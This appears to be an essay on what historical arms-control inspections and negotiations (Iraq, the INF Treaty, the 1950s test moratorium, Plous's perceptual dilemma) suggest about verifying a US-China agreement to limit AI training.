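By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and had nothing left for inspectors to find, but it continued to obstruct them. Almost all the visits it blocked involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

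Inspectors looking for forbidden AI training runs could make the same mistake. If China refused to open a data centre that its security services used, the United States could not safely conclude that a forbidden run was taking place there.

States may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces, although both British and French officials said inspections had worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain resisted partly because inspections would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if the French found out, they would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend France.

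The INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, shows how negotiators can reduce the danger that inspections will expose secrets. Washington first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors inside its own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, the two sides agreed to far more limited access. At one Soviet factory, which made both a banned missile and a similar legal one, American inspectors used a sensor at the gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the legal missile's design.

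Coe and Vaynman's comparison of the two rounds is better evidence than a list of successful treaties because it includes a failure. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, and Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so it is hard to say how much the sensor would have achieved under his predecessors.

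### Whether data-centre inspections carry the same cost

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal fewer military secrets when the sites belong to civilian companies with no part in national security. This gives some hope for AI, because companies own most large American data centres. But some of these companies also work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and inspectors might have to check the sites used for that work too.

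The theory also implies that weapons need more intrusive inspections when a state can make them quickly, at many sites and with civilian equipment. All three conditions could apply to AI training, especially as developers learn to spread it over several data centres.

Inspections would probably pose different risks to each country. Coe and Vaynman think that inspections endanger closed societies more, because outsiders know less about them to begin with. That would make China more reluctant to accept inspections. The United States has more advanced models to protect, and an inspector who learned how to train one could take that knowledge home. Unlike a visit to a missile factory, this might give a rival much of what it needs to catch up.

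AI inspectors would therefore want something like the sensor at the factory gate, and Harack's neutral data centres would roughly provide it. The sensor worked because the two missiles had different dimensions. Inspectors would need an equally clear difference between forbidden training and permitted safety research, and nobody has found one that works in every case.

A neutral inspectorate could report only its verdict, but both countries would have to trust its staff. Beijing would have reason not to, because the inspection teams in Iraq had been infiltrated.

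A broader ban would also reduce the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could have verified that ban much more easily than a ban on tanks, but it would have wrecked part of the civilian economy. Stopping all large AI training, or all new data centres, involves a similar trade-off.

### Whether the superpowers misread each other

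Researchers long described the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Deutsch applies that description to the hydrogen bomb. American leaders believed that the Soviet Union would test such a bomb if it developed one first, so they went ahead with their own, and the Soviet Union then tried to catch up.

Plous (1985), also a psychologist, questioned whether the two governments had those preferences. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, he surveyed US senators and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. The results fitted what he called a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma.

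In a perceptual dilemma, each side prefers mutual disarmament to any other outcome and fears disarming alone most. But each believes the other would rather be the only one armed, so both arm, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. In the terms used for AI, this is a trust dilemma in which each side misjudges the other's preferences.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate how Soviet and American leaders ranked the possible outcomes of the arms race. He concluded that the leaders' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that the race was later better described as a perceptual dilemma, in which each side misreads what the other wants. An AI race could likewise begin with a real conflict of interests and continue because of a misunderstanding.

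The surveys have limits. Senators may prefer to say they want disarmament, and stand-ins for Soviet leaders cannot show what those leaders privately wanted. Legislators in Canberra and Jerusalem could report only how the rivalry looked from outside. The secret biological weapons programme shows that at least one government did sometimes want to be the only one with a weapon.

If the United States and China are in a perceptual dilemma, one of them could try to correct the other's belief by holding back first. An experiment in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) compared a strategy of matching the other player's choices with one that began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. Plous's 1993 paper recommends a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which caps what a state can lose if its rival does not respond. In Gan's example, a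 leader six months ahead could stop for a month or two with little danger of being overtaken.

Timing affects what such a gesture reveals. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests if the West did the same. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was about to begin its own. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick". If the United States offered to pause AI training just after finishing a major run, Beijing would probably be similarly dismissive.

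### The agreements that states never made

States were usually able to sign the treaties people remember because the weapons were easy to see or inspections were safe enough, so their record is weak evidence of how well a treaty on something harder to see would work. Coe and Vaynman stress that such agreements are rare. The three periods of rivalry they study include several treaties, yet account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

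Many possible agreements also fail before anyone discusses inspections. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that research on arms control concentrates on how rivals can prove compliance, but that rivals must first be willing to negotiate. It is also uncertain whether the United States and China are willing to negotiate over AI.

States sometimes signed successful arms control treaties for reasons other than a shared wish to stop the race. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified agreements helped keep the nuclear arms race from worsening. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance over other states. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that American policymakers have sought an advantage over their rivals as well as stability and disarmament,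 and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Washington and Beijing might likewise find it easier to agree on keeping frontier AI from other countries than on stopping their own work.

### What is different about AI

A breach of the naval treaty took years to matter, so the other powers could wait for proof. In Gan's example, a secret AI programme needs a year or less to overtake the leader. The test-ban negotiators spent years discussing which earthquakes to investigate, and AI inspectors who worked at that pace would be far too slow.

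Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that speed alone need not prevent an agreement. If inspectors detect a breach at once and reveal nothing else, the other state can respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty. But this holds only if the state stays ready to respond. American laboratories lost some of that readiness during the test moratorium, and an AI company might lose researchers and investors during a long pause.

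An AI developer also does not need to run a test that outsiders can detect. A state may have to explode a new bomb to learn whether it works, and seismometers can detect the explosion. But engineers can test a new model inside the data centre that trained it, using a tiny share of the compute.

In most earlier arms races, governments bought weapons that earned no money for anyone outside the arms industry. An agreement to buy fewer left both sides richer, which is why Coe and Vaynman can assume that there is always a gain to share. But private companies train AI models to sell them. A pause would reduce those companies' revenue and delay better products for their customers, so the gain from an agreement could be much smaller, or zero.

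The danger of AI could offset some of this loss. Fallout was the nuclear arms race's closest parallel to a danger that harms even the winner. It spread around the world, and after the tests of 1961 and 1962 some scientists warned that radioactive iodine in milk might be reaching dangerous levels. The governments gave up the tests that contaminated their own people but continued to improve their weapons by testing underground.

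Separating the danger from the advantage in this way would be harder with AI. Governments can ban particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and go on training stronger models. But if the main danger is losing control of those models, the training that promises an advantage also creates the danger. Governments that take the danger seriously would have more reason to accept a full ban than they had in 1963, but they would also have to verify training, which is the hardest activity to see.
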